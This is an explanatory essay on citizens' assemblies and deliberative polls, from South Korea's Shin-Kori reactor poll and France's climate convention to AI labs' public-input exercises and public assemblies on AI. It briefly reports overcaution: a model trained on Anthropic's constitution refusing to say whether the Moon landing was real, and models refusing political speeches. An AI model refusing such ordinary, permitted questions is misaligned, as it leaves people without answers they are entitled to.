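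The process was run by a committee of nine, and the government had let supporters and opponents of the reactors name candidates they wanted kept off the committee. According to Participedia, the committee surveyed 20,000 people from 160 groups defined by region, sex and age. Of these, 5,981, or 30%, were willing to take part. That is far more than the usual response to a letter, but these people had already agreed to answer a survey. The committee then drew 500 of them at random, balancing the sample by sex, age and opinion of the reactors (for, against or undecided). Balancing by opinion kept enthusiasts from either camp from dominating the sample, which quotas for age and sex could not have done.

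On 16 September, 478 people came to an orientation. They later received a 70-page book with two chapters by the committee and one by each side. In half the copies, the two sides' chapters were in the opposite order. Experts checked the numbers in the book but not the other arguments. There were also eleven online lectures, with a participation rate of 92%.

From 13 to 15 October, 471 members met in Cheonan for four sessions, on the general arguments, safety and the environment, economics, and the final choice. In each session the two sides gave presentations, and members talked for an hour in groups of nine or ten. Each group could then put one question to each side, which had two minutes to answer. Many members complained that an hour was too short. In a group of ten, it gave each person six minutes, minus the time spent agreeing on the group's questions.

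The committee surveyed opinion four times, starting with the original 20,000. Support for finishing the reactors grew, and much of the growth came from people who had been undecided. Kim, Lee and Ngumo (2019), in *Analysis of the results of Participatory Surveys for Public Deliberation on Shin-Gori*, count about 130 undecided members before the three-day meeting and about 13 after it. Most of those who began undecided ended up in favour. Jung (2017), in *Shin-Kori reactor construction gets go-ahead*, reports that the head of the committee said many people in their twenties and thirties had also changed their views.

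### The verdict and what Moon did with it

In the final survey, 59.5% wanted to finish the reactors and 40.5% wanted to abandon them. Kim and Yim (2018), in *Compensation to Local Residents*, give the raw count as 275 to 196 (58.4% to 41.6%), so the published percentages are presumably weighted. If forty of the 275 had switched sides, a majority would have wanted to abandon the reactors.

Chance alone probably didn't produce the 59.5% majority, although the vote sounds close. For a simple random sample, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.595 × 0.405 ÷ 471), or about 4.4 percentage points, which gives a range of roughly 55% to 64%, all above half. Jung reports a margin of 3.5 points, and a stratified sample can have a smaller margin than a simple one. But this calculation covers only the chance involved in selecting members. It doesn't account for any difference between people who were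 willing to give up a weekend and people who weren't, or show how the same members would have voted after different lectures.

Asked more broadly about the future of nuclear power, 53.2% of the members wanted to reduce it, 35.5% to keep it at its current level and 9.7% to expand it. By the same calculation, the poll can't quite establish that more than half of Koreans would have chosen a reduction, but members who wanted less nuclear power outnumbered those who wanted more by five to one.

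Members could want less nuclear power and also want the two reactors finished without contradicting themselves. Isozaki (2018), in *Policy Shift of Energy Policy and the ‘Public Opinion’ in South Korea*, suggests that they cared most about safety but thought the country could not switch to renewable energy immediately. She criticises Japanese newspapers for reporting the result as a rejection of Moon's phase-out.

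Moon accepted the verdict on 22 October and, in a statement quoted in World Nuclear News' *South Korean president accepts public decision*, asked supporters of his pledge to do the same. Two days later the government confirmed that work would resume and published a plan to reduce the number of reactors to 14 by 2038. Resuming work was easy because the contractors only had to go back to their jobs. The long-term reduction depended on later governments, and it didn't last. By January 2026, 70% of respondents in a nationwide survey wanted planned new reactors to go ahead, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Ministry Releases Results of Nationwide Public Opinion Survey*, and the paper expected the government to proceed with two.

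### Japan's poll after Fukushima

Five years before Shin-Kori, Japan's government used a deliberative poll much more loosely. After the Fukushima disaster of March 2011, it proposed three options for nuclear power's share of electricity in 2030: zero, 15%, or 20% to 25%. In August 2012, 285 people met for two days. They spent six hours in discussion, in groups of about 15 and in full sessions with experts, as Eco-Business' *Deliberative opinion poll conducted on future energy choices* describes.

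Support for the zero-nuclear option rose from 32.6% to 47%, according to *Support for nuke-free Japan rises to 47% after voter discussions*. But the organisers surveyed the participants twice before the debate, and Eco-Business' *Japan citizens favor zero nuclear in debate over energy options* reports a rise of five percentage points during the debate. Most of the change came before the participants met. Perhaps the briefing material persuaded them, or they followed the news more closely once they knew they would have to discuss it.

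After Shin-Kori, an official of the Korea Nuclear Society said that accurate information had eased the members' worries. It is hard to generalise from this, because participants in Japan also learned more but moved towards closing every reactor. The two governments asked different questions, and Japan's poll came only seventeen months after a meltdown. Still, the contrast is some evidence against a built-in bias in deliberative polling for or against nuclear power.

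Matsui (2020), in *Nuclear Policy Decision Making and Deliberative Democracy*, judges the Japanese sample far less representative than the Korean one. He adds that Japan did not involve the interested parties and that its government was much less committed to the result. Officials considered the poll alongside public hearings, written comments and newspaper surveys. The government's energy council then proposed ending nuclear power "by the 2030s", which could mean nine years later than the zero option. The poll's influence is hard to determine because tens of thousands of people were demonstrating against nuclear power in Tokyo every week. A new government took office after the election that December and dropped the target.

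According to *nuclear energy policy and national deliberative poll*, the participants could not find any authority they trusted on the key questions, including nuclear specialists. This casts doubt on the hope that better expert advice will settle such disputes.

### France's climate convention and the promise of "no filter"

President Emmanuel Macron announced the Citizens' Convention for Climate in April 2019, after months of "yellow vest" protests that had begun over a fuel tax. He promised to submit its most fully developed proposals "without filter" to a referendum or to parliament, or to implement them by regulation. *Convention Citoyenne pour le Climat* (Pech and Pisani-Ferry, 2020) treats this commitment as part of the convention's design from the start.

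The convention's 150 members, drawn by lot, first met in October 2019. According to CESE, the official advisory council that hosted them, their task was to find ways of cutting France's greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from the 1990 level by 2030, "in a spirit of social justice". The government had set the goal, but the members could choose how to reach it, which gave them far more freedom than the Koreans, who could only answer questions written by others. Over seven sessions they produced 149 proposals, which they delivered in June 2020. Many had overwhelming support among the members. Mehr Demokratie's *Recommendations of the French Climate Assembly* records that 85% voted to add the protection of biodiversity and the climate to Article 1 of the constitution.

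Eight days after receiving the proposals, Macron rejected three of them: a lower speed limit on motorways, a tax on dividends and a change to the constitution's preamble. He promised to pass on the other 146. In July the campaign group Attac complained in *Convention Citoyenne pour le Climat* (2020) that the government had stayed vague throughout the convention about how it would treat the proposals, and that Macron had meant to make the final selection himself.

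Much of the later argument was over what "without filter" meant. The Convention Citoyenne pour le Climat said in a statement that it meant nobody would reformulate or adapt the proposals before passing them on. The government did adapt them, and where the members wanted a new crime of "ecocide" for severe damage to the environment, its bill created a lesser offence. When the members later graded the government's response, they gave it 2.7 out of 10 on ecocide, Natura Sciences reports. A source at the environment ministry said the low marks were no surprise and that the government had been open about disagreeing on some measures.

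Counts of how many of the convention's proposals France adopted differ because they define adoption differently. Ecocide counts as adopted if any new law on the subject is enough, but not by the convention's own definition. The count also depends on when it was made, because a measure can be in a bill for months before it is changed or dropped, and on whether the government gets credit for things it had already planned. The three proposals refused outright are about the only ones that are easy to count.

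Macron had also promised something he could only partly deliver, since a president can send a proposal to parliament but cannot make parliament pass it. In 2021 the government put forward an amendment to Article 1 based on the convention's text. The two houses could not agree on the wording, and the referendum the members had asked for never took place. Moon's promise was much easier to check. It concerned one plant and a yes-or-no answer, as in Austria's vote on Zwentendorf, and anyone could see whether construction had resumed.

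### What members learned, and who steered them

The evidence that ordinary people can handle technical subjects is fairly good. The Korean members treated the fate of two reactors and the future of nuclear power as separate questions. In a similar Korean exercise on nuclear waste in 2020, the share of correct answers about energy imports rose from 48.2% to 68.5%, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Review Committee Concludes on "Centralized Interim Storage and Disposal" of Spent Nuclear*. Berghmans, Rüdinger and Saujot (2020) concluded in *La Convention citoyenne sur le climat* that the French members had understood both the technical detail and the political disputes behind it.

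It is less clear that discussion taught the participants. A fair test would give a second group the same book and lectures but no meeting, and the timing of the changes in Japan suggests that this group might learn quite a lot. Knowing more also does not guarantee good decisions. Choi, in *Innovations in Managing Intractable Public Conflicts*, thinks that deliberative polling worked for Shin-Kori but says that its later use for South Korea's college entrance rules produced "disappointing results".

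People who control the question and the reading material can do much to influence the answer. Huang and colleagues argue that the Korean government kept the larger issue, whether to use nuclear power at all, off the agenda. It allowed three months for the process to avoid delaying an official electricity plan. Anti-nuclear groups asked for extra places for young people and for residents near nuclear plants, but the government refused. The request had some merit, since the owners expected to run the reactors until 2082. But with extra places, the sample would no longer have matched the country's population.

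Supporters of the reactors also had complaints. The Korean Nuclear Society (2017) said they had raised 19 objections to their opponents' chapter of the book. By its count, the final version corrected two of the disputed passages, added notes to five and left the other twelve unchanged. Complaints from both sides make it less plausible that the committee simply favored one of them, but they don't prove that it was fair.

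Kim and Yim found a more specific sign of influence. In the final survey, members' written comments included 189 mentions of local people, companies and land, which the lectures and debates had hardly covered. The opponents of the reactors had given a presentation on the hardships of people living near nuclear plants just before the survey. Kim and Yim conclude that the last thing members heard had swayed them. This is a plausible explanation for the comments, but members might already have cared about the neighbours. It also can't explain the main result, because the opponents lost.

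Huang and colleagues conclude that politicians in South Korea and Taiwan used participation to promote their own agendas. But the South Korean poll went against Moon's pledge, so if he wanted to rig it in the pledge's favour, he failed. Huang and colleagues also report a subtler criticism, that the poll let him drop an expensive promise without taking the blame. The two criticisms can't both be fully right, but a politician may well call a deliberative poll because either result would be convenient.

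### Why should everyone else accept the result?

Even with better sampling, Moon's request to his supporters would raise a problem, because they had voted for a winning candidate who promised to stop the reactors, and 471 strangers then decided against doing so.

The philosopher Cristina Lafont makes this objection in her 2020 book *Democracy without Shortcuts*. People are supposed to trust a randomly selected panel because its members resemble them, but deliberation is meant to let members change their minds, and once they have, they no longer think like the people outside. A citizen who has not heard the same arguments can't know whether she would have changed her mind too. If the panel's decision binds her anyway, Lafont argues, she has to defer blindly to people she did not choose and cannot remove. The decision also doesn't change public opinion, so the policy may not last.

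For example, an opponent of the Shin-Kori reactors could reply that 196 members had studied the matter for a month and still agreed with her. She has no particular reason to think that she would have been among the 275 who did not.

A jury applies laws that elected representatives have made, whereas a panel with binding authority would make policy itself. This weakens the common answer that people defer to others all the time, for instance to juries. A better answer for South Korea is that Moon remained responsible for the decision, and voters could punish his party for it. That addresses accountability but gives outsiders no reason to agree with the decision. The Korean committee went some way towards giving them one by holding debates around the country, publishing the minutes of its meetings and arranging televised arguments between academics, but it is unclear how many people followed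 these closely enough to change their minds.

Lafont would keep such panels but have them inform and provoke public debate instead of deciding for everyone. *Should We Use Citizens' Assemblies to Make Health Policy?* notes that a few theorists, by contrast, would replace elected legislatures with people chosen by lot, but that nearly all real assemblies have given advice as part of ordinary policymaking.

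Ireland made a practical compromise by combining citizens' assemblies with referendums. Its assemblies recommended legalising same-sex marriage and abortion, and the government put constitutional amendments on both to national votes. Voters approved them in 2015 and 2018. Every voter could read what the members had concluded and reject it. This answers most of Lafont's objection, but a country can hold only a limited number of referendums. The French convention asked for referendums on two constitutional amendments and on ecocide, and left its other proposals to the government and parliament.

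## AI companies ask the public how their models should behave, 2022 to 2026

Unlike French voters, who could remove Macron if they disliked what he did with the convention's proposals, users of OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, cannot remove the company's leaders. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its release, according to DemNext's *Public deliberation can't be an afterthought in AI governance*. OpenAI and the other frontier labs, which develop the most capable AI models, had to decide how a chatbot should respond to a question about abortion, for example, or a request for a speech attacking a politician. Small groups of employees wrote these rules for systems that hundreds of millions of people would use. OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec, and Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, calls its document a constitution.

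Several labs began asking the public how their models should behave, partly because some of their staff thought that no single company should decide this for everyone. Researchers had also found that the models tended to reflect the values of a narrow part of society. There was a business case too. In *Democratic AI is Possible*, Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025) argue that sharing some hard decisions with the public would cost a company less than regulation or a loss of trust. Two of the group worked at Meta, the owner of Facebook.

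### Early trials at Meta and OpenAI

Meta began its Community Forums with Stanford University in 2022. The first forum dealt with bullying in virtual reality, and a later one with chatbots. The forums were deliberative polls, like South Korea's on the Shin-Kori reactors. Meta wanted them to be representative, but as Ovadya and colleagues point out, they only inform its policies and product decisions. If Meta adopts a rule that a forum favoured, outsiders can't easily tell whether the forum influenced the decision or Meta had already planned it.

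In 2023 OpenAI paid ten outside teams to test ways of learning what the public wanted from AI, in a programme called Democratic Inputs to AI. Their methods ranged from deliberative polling to inviting communities to probe a model for bad behaviour, according to the Odyssean Institute, a critic of the programme that promotes its own method of public deliberation. OpenAI was paying for methods more than for the public's answers, and the teams could only advise it. The institute complains that OpenAI asked applicants how AI could improve democracy instead of asking the harder question of how OpenAI could develop AI democratically.

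### A constitution from a thousand Americans

Also in 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, trained a model on principles that members of the public had proposed. They built on a method that Anthropic already used. In Constitutional AI, developers write principles in the form "Choose the response that is more X". An AI uses them to choose between possible answers, and the model learns from those choices. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, describe how they replaced the company's principles with the public's:

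1. **Participants.** A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults who matched the population on age, gender, income and region. Its data did not allow the researchers to balance the sample by race. They screened out people who had never read about generative AI or discussed it, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data.
2. **Statements.** The researchers posted 21 examples on a website, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's own constitution. Participants had to vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on at least 30 statements before adding their own. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.
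3. **Moderation.** The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful statements and demands that new principles could not meet, which left 275. They dropped "The AI should report illegal activity", for example, because the model had no means of reporting anything.
4. **Selection.** Software sorted the participants into two groups by how they had voted. The researchers then kept the statements with the most support across both groups, stopping at 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's constitution.
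5. **Training.** They merged similar statements and reworded them, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". They then trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same.

The rule for selecting statements strongly influenced the result. Each statement's score, its "group-aware consensus", was the share of the first group that agreed with it multiplied by the share of the second group that agreed. Suppose 95% of an 800-member group and 20% of a 200-member group agree with a statement. Overall, 80% of people agree, but the score is only 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.19. The cut-off turned out to be 0.723, so this statement would fail. A statement that 86% of each group agreed with would score 0.74 and pass. The formula protects a minority from a large majority, but it also tends to eliminate principles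 that the two groups dispute, where a company most needs to know whose view should prevail.

About half the ideas in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on objectivity and impartiality, and on making answers accessible, including to people with disabilities. The two models performed almost identically on tests of general knowledge (72.3% for the public's model and 72.4% for the other) and school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%).

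The main difference was in a test for social bias, in which a model is asked questions about people without enough information to answer them, to see whether it falls back on stereotypes. The public's model showed less bias in all nine categories, including age, race and religion. But human raters scored the model trained on Anthropic's constitution slightly better for harmlessness, though the difference was barely statistically significant.

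The public's model was also two to three percentage points worse at reproducing Americans' political opinions, whether conservative or liberal. The researchers think this is because it declined to give an opinion more often. That seems consistent with what participants had asked for, since people who want an impartial chatbot may not want one that shares their politics. The same model was more forthcoming on factual questions. When asked whether the Moon landing was fake, it explained the scientific consensus that the landing was real, while the model with Anthropic's constitution refused to answer.

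These results are good evidence that a lab can use public input in training without making a model noticeably less capable. They are weaker evidence that the model behaved as the public asked, because the researchers had no direct measure of how closely it followed its constitution. It was also a research model, though according to Ovadya and colleagues, Anthropic later used one of the public's clauses to train a model it released.

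### OpenAI compares its rules with people's preferences

OpenAI had already revised its Model Spec in February 2025 in response to outside feedback and its own research, according to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025). That August, OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reported a more systematic study of about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. Participants had to be able to read English but could write their comments in their own language.

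Each person reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people might reasonably disagree about the best answer. For each prompt, they ranked four possible answers and explained the ranking. They also scored a list of criteria for a good answer and could add their own.

Participants never read the Model Spec, so OpenAI measured their agreement with it indirectly, by instructing an AI model, GPT-5 Thinking, to rank the same answers according to the Spec. On average, people agreed with this "Model Spec Ranker" about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

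The 80% figure is easy to overinterpret. If it measures how often people and the ranker preferred the same answer out of two, guessing would score 50%. OpenAI also acknowledges that the ranker had already been trained on human preferences, which probably influenced how it interpreted the Spec. Some of the agreement might therefore come from that training and not from a match between the written rules and people's views. A different model might have interpreted the same rules differently.

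OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. In one, an AI looked for patterns in the disagreements, drafted new wording and checked whether the ranker then agreed with people more often. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and an AI judged whether participants' written reasons supported them. Only the researcher noticed that people would want a model to recognise an indirect hint of suicidal intent. But OpenAI expects to need the automated method for larger studies, because a researcher cannot read the comments of a million people. The company did not ask participants whether the proposals reflected what they had meant.

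### What OpenAI changed and what it refused

In an internal review, staff then weighed the proposals against safety policy and product plans. OpenAI updated the Spec in September 2025, and its *Model Release Notes* credit the study with "several other improvements" to two of the Spec's sections.

The best-documented change concerns political persuasion. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a software vendor's summary of the study, gives the wording before and after. The old text allowed "general persuasive political content" as long as it didn't exploit the characteristics of a person or group to manipulate them. The new text allows content for "an unspecified or broad audience" on the same condition, and adds that this applies whatever the topic, politician or party. OpenAI (2025) included the new wording in the Model Spec it published that October. The old rule already allowed users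 to ask for a persuasive speech, so the change mainly made it harder for a model to refuse because of whom the speech was about.

OpenAI did not adopt two ambitious proposals. Many participants wanted the models to write political content tailored to particular people, and a large share wanted them to write erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI rejected the first for fear of political targeting on a huge scale. It had no objection in principle to the second, but postponed it for more research and work on safeguards. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) gives the same account of both decisions. The October Spec still prohibited both, with exceptions for sexual content in contexts such as science and art.

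An example in the Spec shows why OpenAI might reasonably overrule the participants on political targeting. A 41-year-old father of two daughters says he is thinking of voting for one candidate and asks the model to change his mind. The model may give him general arguments for the other candidate, but not a case built around his age and family. If the model tailored its case, anyone could pose as such a man to get a script for manipulating men like him. A participant ranking four answers to a single prompt could easily miss this danger.

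The same document has an example in which the model should agree to write a paragraph criticising "conversion therapy" for gay and trans people. The example may be a response to the gap over pseudoscience, though OpenAI does not link the two in its release notes.

The study was more likely to lead to small changes than large ones. OpenAI distinguished clarifications, which fit the Spec's existing principles, from changes of principle. It also wrote that it was less likely to adopt changes to rules with higher authority. The ban on targeted political persuasion is at the highest level, which no user or developer can override, and the ban on erotica is one level below. So participants had the most influence where they already roughly agreed with the company. Still, OpenAI voluntarily published the proposals it had rejected and its reasons, which is more than the Manhattan Project's scientists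 got from the US government, though it has no duty to respond next time.

### Later input, and Anthropic's new constitution

In January 2026 OpenAI researchers reused the study's data in *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026). They collected about 15,000 criteria for good answers to 986 prompts, which participants had scored from −10 to 10. Some criteria contradicted each other. For example, on a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one participant wanted no moral or religious commentary and another wanted relevant Islamic context. The researchers published a full list that keeps such conflicts and a short list with up to four compatible, highly rated criteria per prompt. The short list is easier to use, but it favours the dominant views among the participants.

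For the full list, they weighted each criterion by its average rating times the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A criterion that 16 people rated 5 on average has a weight of 5 × 2 = 10, while one that only its author rated, at 8, has a weight of 8. An answer's score is the total weight of the criteria it meets, divided by the highest possible total.

To test the scores, the researchers had 982 people, including 297 new participants, rank fresh answers to 140 of the prompts. People preferred the higher-scoring of two answers a little over 60% of the time, a modest improvement on the 50% expected from guessing. The scores predicted the crowd's average ranking better, putting about three-quarters of the pairs in the right order. Even an accurate score would describe only the preferences of the people surveyed, and Hitzig and colleagues warn that a higher score is not always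 better.

Other companies have collected similar data. *Community Alignment Dataset* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), a project involving Meta's researchers, gathered preferences in several languages.

Anthropic has since interviewed nearly 81,000 of its users about what they want from AI, about eighty times as many people as took part in its 2023 exercise. Interviews can reveal worries that nobody would have thought to put in a questionnaire. But these interviews left out people who avoid Claude, and Britain's GM Nation debate showed that even a very large group of volunteers can be unrepresentative. Anthropic had shown that it could train a model on principles the public had chosen, but it continued to write the main ones itself. In January 2026 it published a new constitution that its staff had written with help from outside experts, without a vote by a public panel.

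OpenAI also keeps the final decision in-house. According to its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), any employee can propose a change to the Spec, and staff from several departments approve the final text. The company writes that public feedback has led to many changes and that it is investing in further work on collective alignment. However, it mentions no new collective alignment study in its release notes for the three Spec updates from October 2025 to August 2026.

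### Rating the exercises

Ovadya and colleagues propose a scale, the Democracy Levels framework, for how much power an organisation has handed over. They modelled it partly on the levels of automation for self-driving cars. An organisation can be at different levels for different decisions. Their running example is a set of rules on how far an AI may try to persuade people.

| Level | What the public process does | Example: rules on persuasion |
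|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | The company writes the rules alone |
| 1 | Informs the decision | A panel makes recommendations, and the company interprets them as it likes |
| 2 | Specifies the decision | The panel writes rules that take effect unless the company amends or vetoes them under a procedure it set beforehand |
| 3 | Binds the company | The company must adopt the panel's rules if they are feasible |
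| 4 | Starts automatically | A particular event, such as the planned release of a model, triggers a binding process |
| 5 | Governs the process itself | Democratic bodies also decide when and how such processes take place |

OpenAI's 2025 study belongs at level 1. It is above level 0 because participants' input led to at least one change in the Spec. Level 2 would have required participants to produce rules that OpenAI could adopt as written, and OpenAI to set its procedure for rejecting them beforehand. Instead, participants ranked answers, and researchers and an AI worked out what rules those rankings implied. OpenAI said it was reluctant to change higher-ranking rules, but that statement appeared in the same report as its decisions and is too vague to count as a procedure for rejecting rules. The study can't be at level 3 or above because it was not binding.

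Ovadya and colleagues also rate Anthropic's 2023 exercise at level 1. It seems closer to level 2 than OpenAI's, because participants wrote the principles and the researchers reworded them as little as they could. It falls short of level 2 because Anthropic made no commitment about what would happen to the principles afterwards. Moon's public promise to accept the Shin-Kori result would put that poll at about level 3, although the promise was not legally binding.

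The level measures only the transfer of power, so the framework has separate questions about quality, such as whether participants are representative, understand the consequences of a decision, and have time to deliberate. OpenAI's study did reasonably well on openness because the company published the data. It did badly on deliberation because each person worked alone and never had to weigh one principle against another. A lab that promised to obey such a study would be bound by quick reactions. So it makes sense to improve the process before moving up the levels, though a company could use the same argument to stay at level 1 indefinitely.

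A technology company can choose to be bound by others' decisions. Meta's Oversight Board makes binding decisions about whether individual posts should stay on the company's platforms, and Ovadya and colleagues place these decisions at level 4. The board's broader policy advice is not binding and counts as level 1. The board does not represent the public, since its members are appointed experts who were neither elected nor drawn by lot.

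### Is it market research?

The Odyssean Institute writes that OpenAI's efforts "look a lot more like market research masquerading as a public good". Its main evidence is that the experiments have no connection to OpenAI's decisions about releasing models, which the company makes with growth in mind. The institute also thinks OpenAI went against its democratic commitments by accepting a $200 million contract with the US Department of Defense, a far more consequential choice than how to word a rule about speeches.

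Claudia Chwalisz of DemNext, which promotes citizens' assemblies, similarly complains that the labs choose the questions and can ignore the answers. She also objects that they work only online, with narrow samples that sometimes exclude people who know little about AI. Anthropic's exercise excluded such people, although chatbots affect many of them. Chwalisz doubts that a company can create genuine oversight of itself by commissioning a process, but she considers the experiments useful building blocks. Some who agree with her want governments to convene the panels, as Taiwan has done, while the political theorist Hélène Landemore has called for scaling up the labs' own exercises.

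The most serious complaint is about the agenda. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) lists the points at which people could have a say in an AI system. The first is whether to build it for a given purpose at all, followed by choosing the training data, labelling the data, designing the model, and deciding what to train it to do. The labs' exercises came near the end of this sequence, when the companies had already decided to build a chatbot and wanted to know how it should behave. No lab used these exercises to ask how fast to develop more powerful models or whether to release the next one. The same happened with GM food and nanotechnology, where the public discussed how to manage a technology that governments or companies were already committed to.

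The labs can fairly answer some of these criticisms. OpenAI describes its study as an early experiment and lists its weaknesses at length, including doubts about whether a process with so many automated parts is legitimate. It is reasonable to test a method on a thousand people before letting it control anything important. Huang and colleagues can also point to a less biased model, which benefits users whatever the company's motives were. Firms rarely publish their market research, but both labs released their data so that others could check and criticise it.

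OpenAI also argues that its data could not capture some risks, such as mass political manipulation, so it could not simply follow participants' preferences. That is a good reason for rejecting the proposal on targeted persuasion, but a weaker one for keeping the public in an advisory role, because the study's design caused much of the problem. OpenAI asked people to judge answers one at a time, without evidence about what would happen if millions of users made the same request. The Danish panels prepared for two weekends and then questioned experts in public. A panel like that could have considered mass manipulation, and might even have reached the same decision as OpenAI.

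The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, quoted by the Odyssean Institute, has a different objection. He thinks adding more participation is expensive and morally short-sighted, and would rather make government agencies more democratic. Ovadya and colleagues reply that government action is crucial but slow, that AI companies operate across borders, and that governments may themselves be undemocratic. These reasons may justify experiments inside companies, but they don't make a company's own process a substitute for outside authority.

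The charge that these exercises are market research seems mostly right about power, though too harsh about motives. The labs, like a market researcher's clients, remained free to do as they liked with the findings. The clearest results in their released products are one clause in the training of a Claude model and a clarified rule about political speeches. Even the Collective Intelligence Project, which ran an exercise with Anthropic, goes well beyond it in *Shared Code*. The paper suggests that companies set up councils of experts and members of the public, independent of management and perhaps with a seat on the board. A single seat would not guarantee much, since the public had three seats on Comsat's board and could still be outvoted twelve to three.

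## Citizens' assemblies on AI convened by public bodies

Governments, unlike companies, can turn citizens' advice on AI into law. Since 2024, a Taiwanese ministry, the Belgian government, a Swiss university and an American county have each brought together randomly chosen people to discuss AI.

### Taiwan's assembly and its fraud law

In early 2024, scammers were running online adverts in Taiwan that used deepfakes, realistic fake videos made with AI. Tang, then the digital minister, later recalled that the government could not simply censor the adverts. The government sent text messages to 200,000 random phone numbers asking what to do, and chose 447 people to deliberate. The official subject was broader than fraud. *Taiwan Deliberation on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, describes four topics on how to use AI against false information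 and forged media, including whether to rely on large platforms to regulate themselves.

The assembly was a deliberative poll, held online on the afternoon of 23 March. According to Participedia, the organisers divided participants into 44 groups, and 436 people completed the surveys both before and after the event. Tang describes the 447 participants as statistically the same as the wider population. But twelve of the groups consisted entirely of people who worked in digital fields, so the other 32 are probably a better guide to public opinion.

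Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs reported that participants wanted large platforms to identify and manage the information they carried. It promised to treat their views as "important references" for policy, which made the assembly a form of consultation. Less than seven weeks after the assembly, the Cabinet approved several anti-fraud bills. These would require foreign platforms such as Facebook and TikTok to register with the government, appoint a legal representative in Taiwan and disclose who was paying for their adverts (Taipei Times, 2024). The Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act followed that year. Platforms now face large fines if they leave up content that is verifiably fake and meant to mislead, according to Melbourne Asia Review's *How Taiwan is trying to defend its democracy from mis/disinformation*.

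Officials had probably started work on the law before the assembly met, because seven weeks is a short time to write several bills, and these also covered prison terms and police surveillance. The assembly may have made ministers more confident about confronting the platforms. Legislators have since changed the Act for their own reasons. The amendments of December 2025 raised penalties for fraud and let prosecutors have suspicious bank accounts flagged (Taipei Times, 2025).

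### Two university assemblies, one chosen by lot

In November 2025 the AI Center at EPFL, a federal technical university in Lausanne, held an assembly for French-speaking Switzerland with the University of Geneva. According to the center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), the organisers sent letters to 7,000 randomly selected addresses. Of the people who received them, 734 completed a survey, and 177 of those were willing to give up four days. The organisers then chose 40 members in a draw weighted to bring the group's makeup closer to that of the region's population.

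| | Survey respondents (734) | Volunteers (177) | Members (40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| University degree or equivalent | 44.0% | 49.2% | 37.5% |
| Living in the canton of Vaud | 17.3% | 26.6% | 22.5% |
| On the political right (8 to 10 on a scale of 0 to 10) | 11.2% | 6.8% | 8.1% |

The members had unusual freedom over the agenda. On the first weekend, they heard experts and sorted their concerns into eight groups. On the second, they cut these to five and wrote 20 proposals. They proposed a federal AI office, an independent body to audit AI providers and users, a label for work made by humans, and a tax or levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses.

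Another proposal was for lasting public funding of AI research, with EPFL among the suggested recipients. EPFL had organised the assembly, and one of its professors had given the introductory lecture. Members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, but people do not always notice how a teacher has influenced them. On average, members also left with a more favourable view of AI. This does not prove that EPFL steered them, but the question would not have arisen with a convenor that had less to gain.

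Two members of the national parliament spoke to the assembly on its first day, but no authority had promised to respond to it. EPFL calls the proposals "a working basis" for later debate.

A one-day "stakeholder assembly" at the University of Edinburgh in spring 2026 brought together 99 people from government, the health service, finance, universities, civic groups and the wider public. It was not a citizens' assembly. Such participants may know far more than a random sample about how a hospital buys software, but their agreement is much weaker evidence of what the public would want after studying the matter. The participants seem to have recognised this difference, since a key recommendation in the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* is that the UK government set up a permanent citizens' assembly on AI, with members chosen by lot.

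### Snohomish County writes rules for itself

Snohomish County, north of Seattle, went further than EPFL because its council agreed in advance to respond. After local reporters found city staff using ChatGPT to answer residents' emails and draft policy, the county council voted 3 to 1 to hold a "civic assembly" on how the county government should use AI. According to HeraldNet's *Help the county write rules for AI’s robots* (2026), the council was expected to explain which proposals it would adopt or reject, and why. The council would still make the decisions.

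The organisers posted 15,000 letters. According to Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government*, they also delivered about 250 by hand to social service organisations and care providers, to reach people without a permanent address. Members received $500 and childcare, and met over three weekends in May and June 2026.

Accounts differ on how many people took part. National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI* gives 40, while KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) gives 29. The voting figures fit 29 better, at least for the final day. A recommendation needed 80% to pass, and one failed with 79%. No number of votes out of 40 rounds to 79%, but 23 out of 29 does, and that is one vote short of passing.

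That recommendation was that the county should use AI as a tool for its employees and not to replace whole departments or types of job. It was among the assembly's most contested issues, and six of the 29 people were enough to block it. Like the consensus formula in Anthropic's 2023 exercise, the 80% threshold favoured proposals that hardly anyone opposed. The organisers partly made up for this by listing proposals with 50% to 80% support separately in the final report.

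Thirty-five recommendations passed. Members wanted the county to:

- keep humans responsible for final decisions;
- tell residents when they are dealing with an AI system, and disclose when staff use AI to answer their emails;
- give residents legal recourse if their data leaks;
- create an oversight board of technical experts, residents and county employees to classify AI systems by risk and plan audits.

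Members learned during the process how much AI the county already used, including number-plate cameras and software that suggests questions to emergency call operators. One asked why they were there if the county was already using it. No county employee addressed the assembly. The county said this was to protect the assembly's independence, but it meant that members had to write rules for staff they could not question. Jessica Rhodes, who works at an elementary school, complained that facilitators kept steering people away from the environmental effects of data centres. She and a few others wrote recommendations on the subject in their own time, and the organisers eventually agreed to add them as an appendix.

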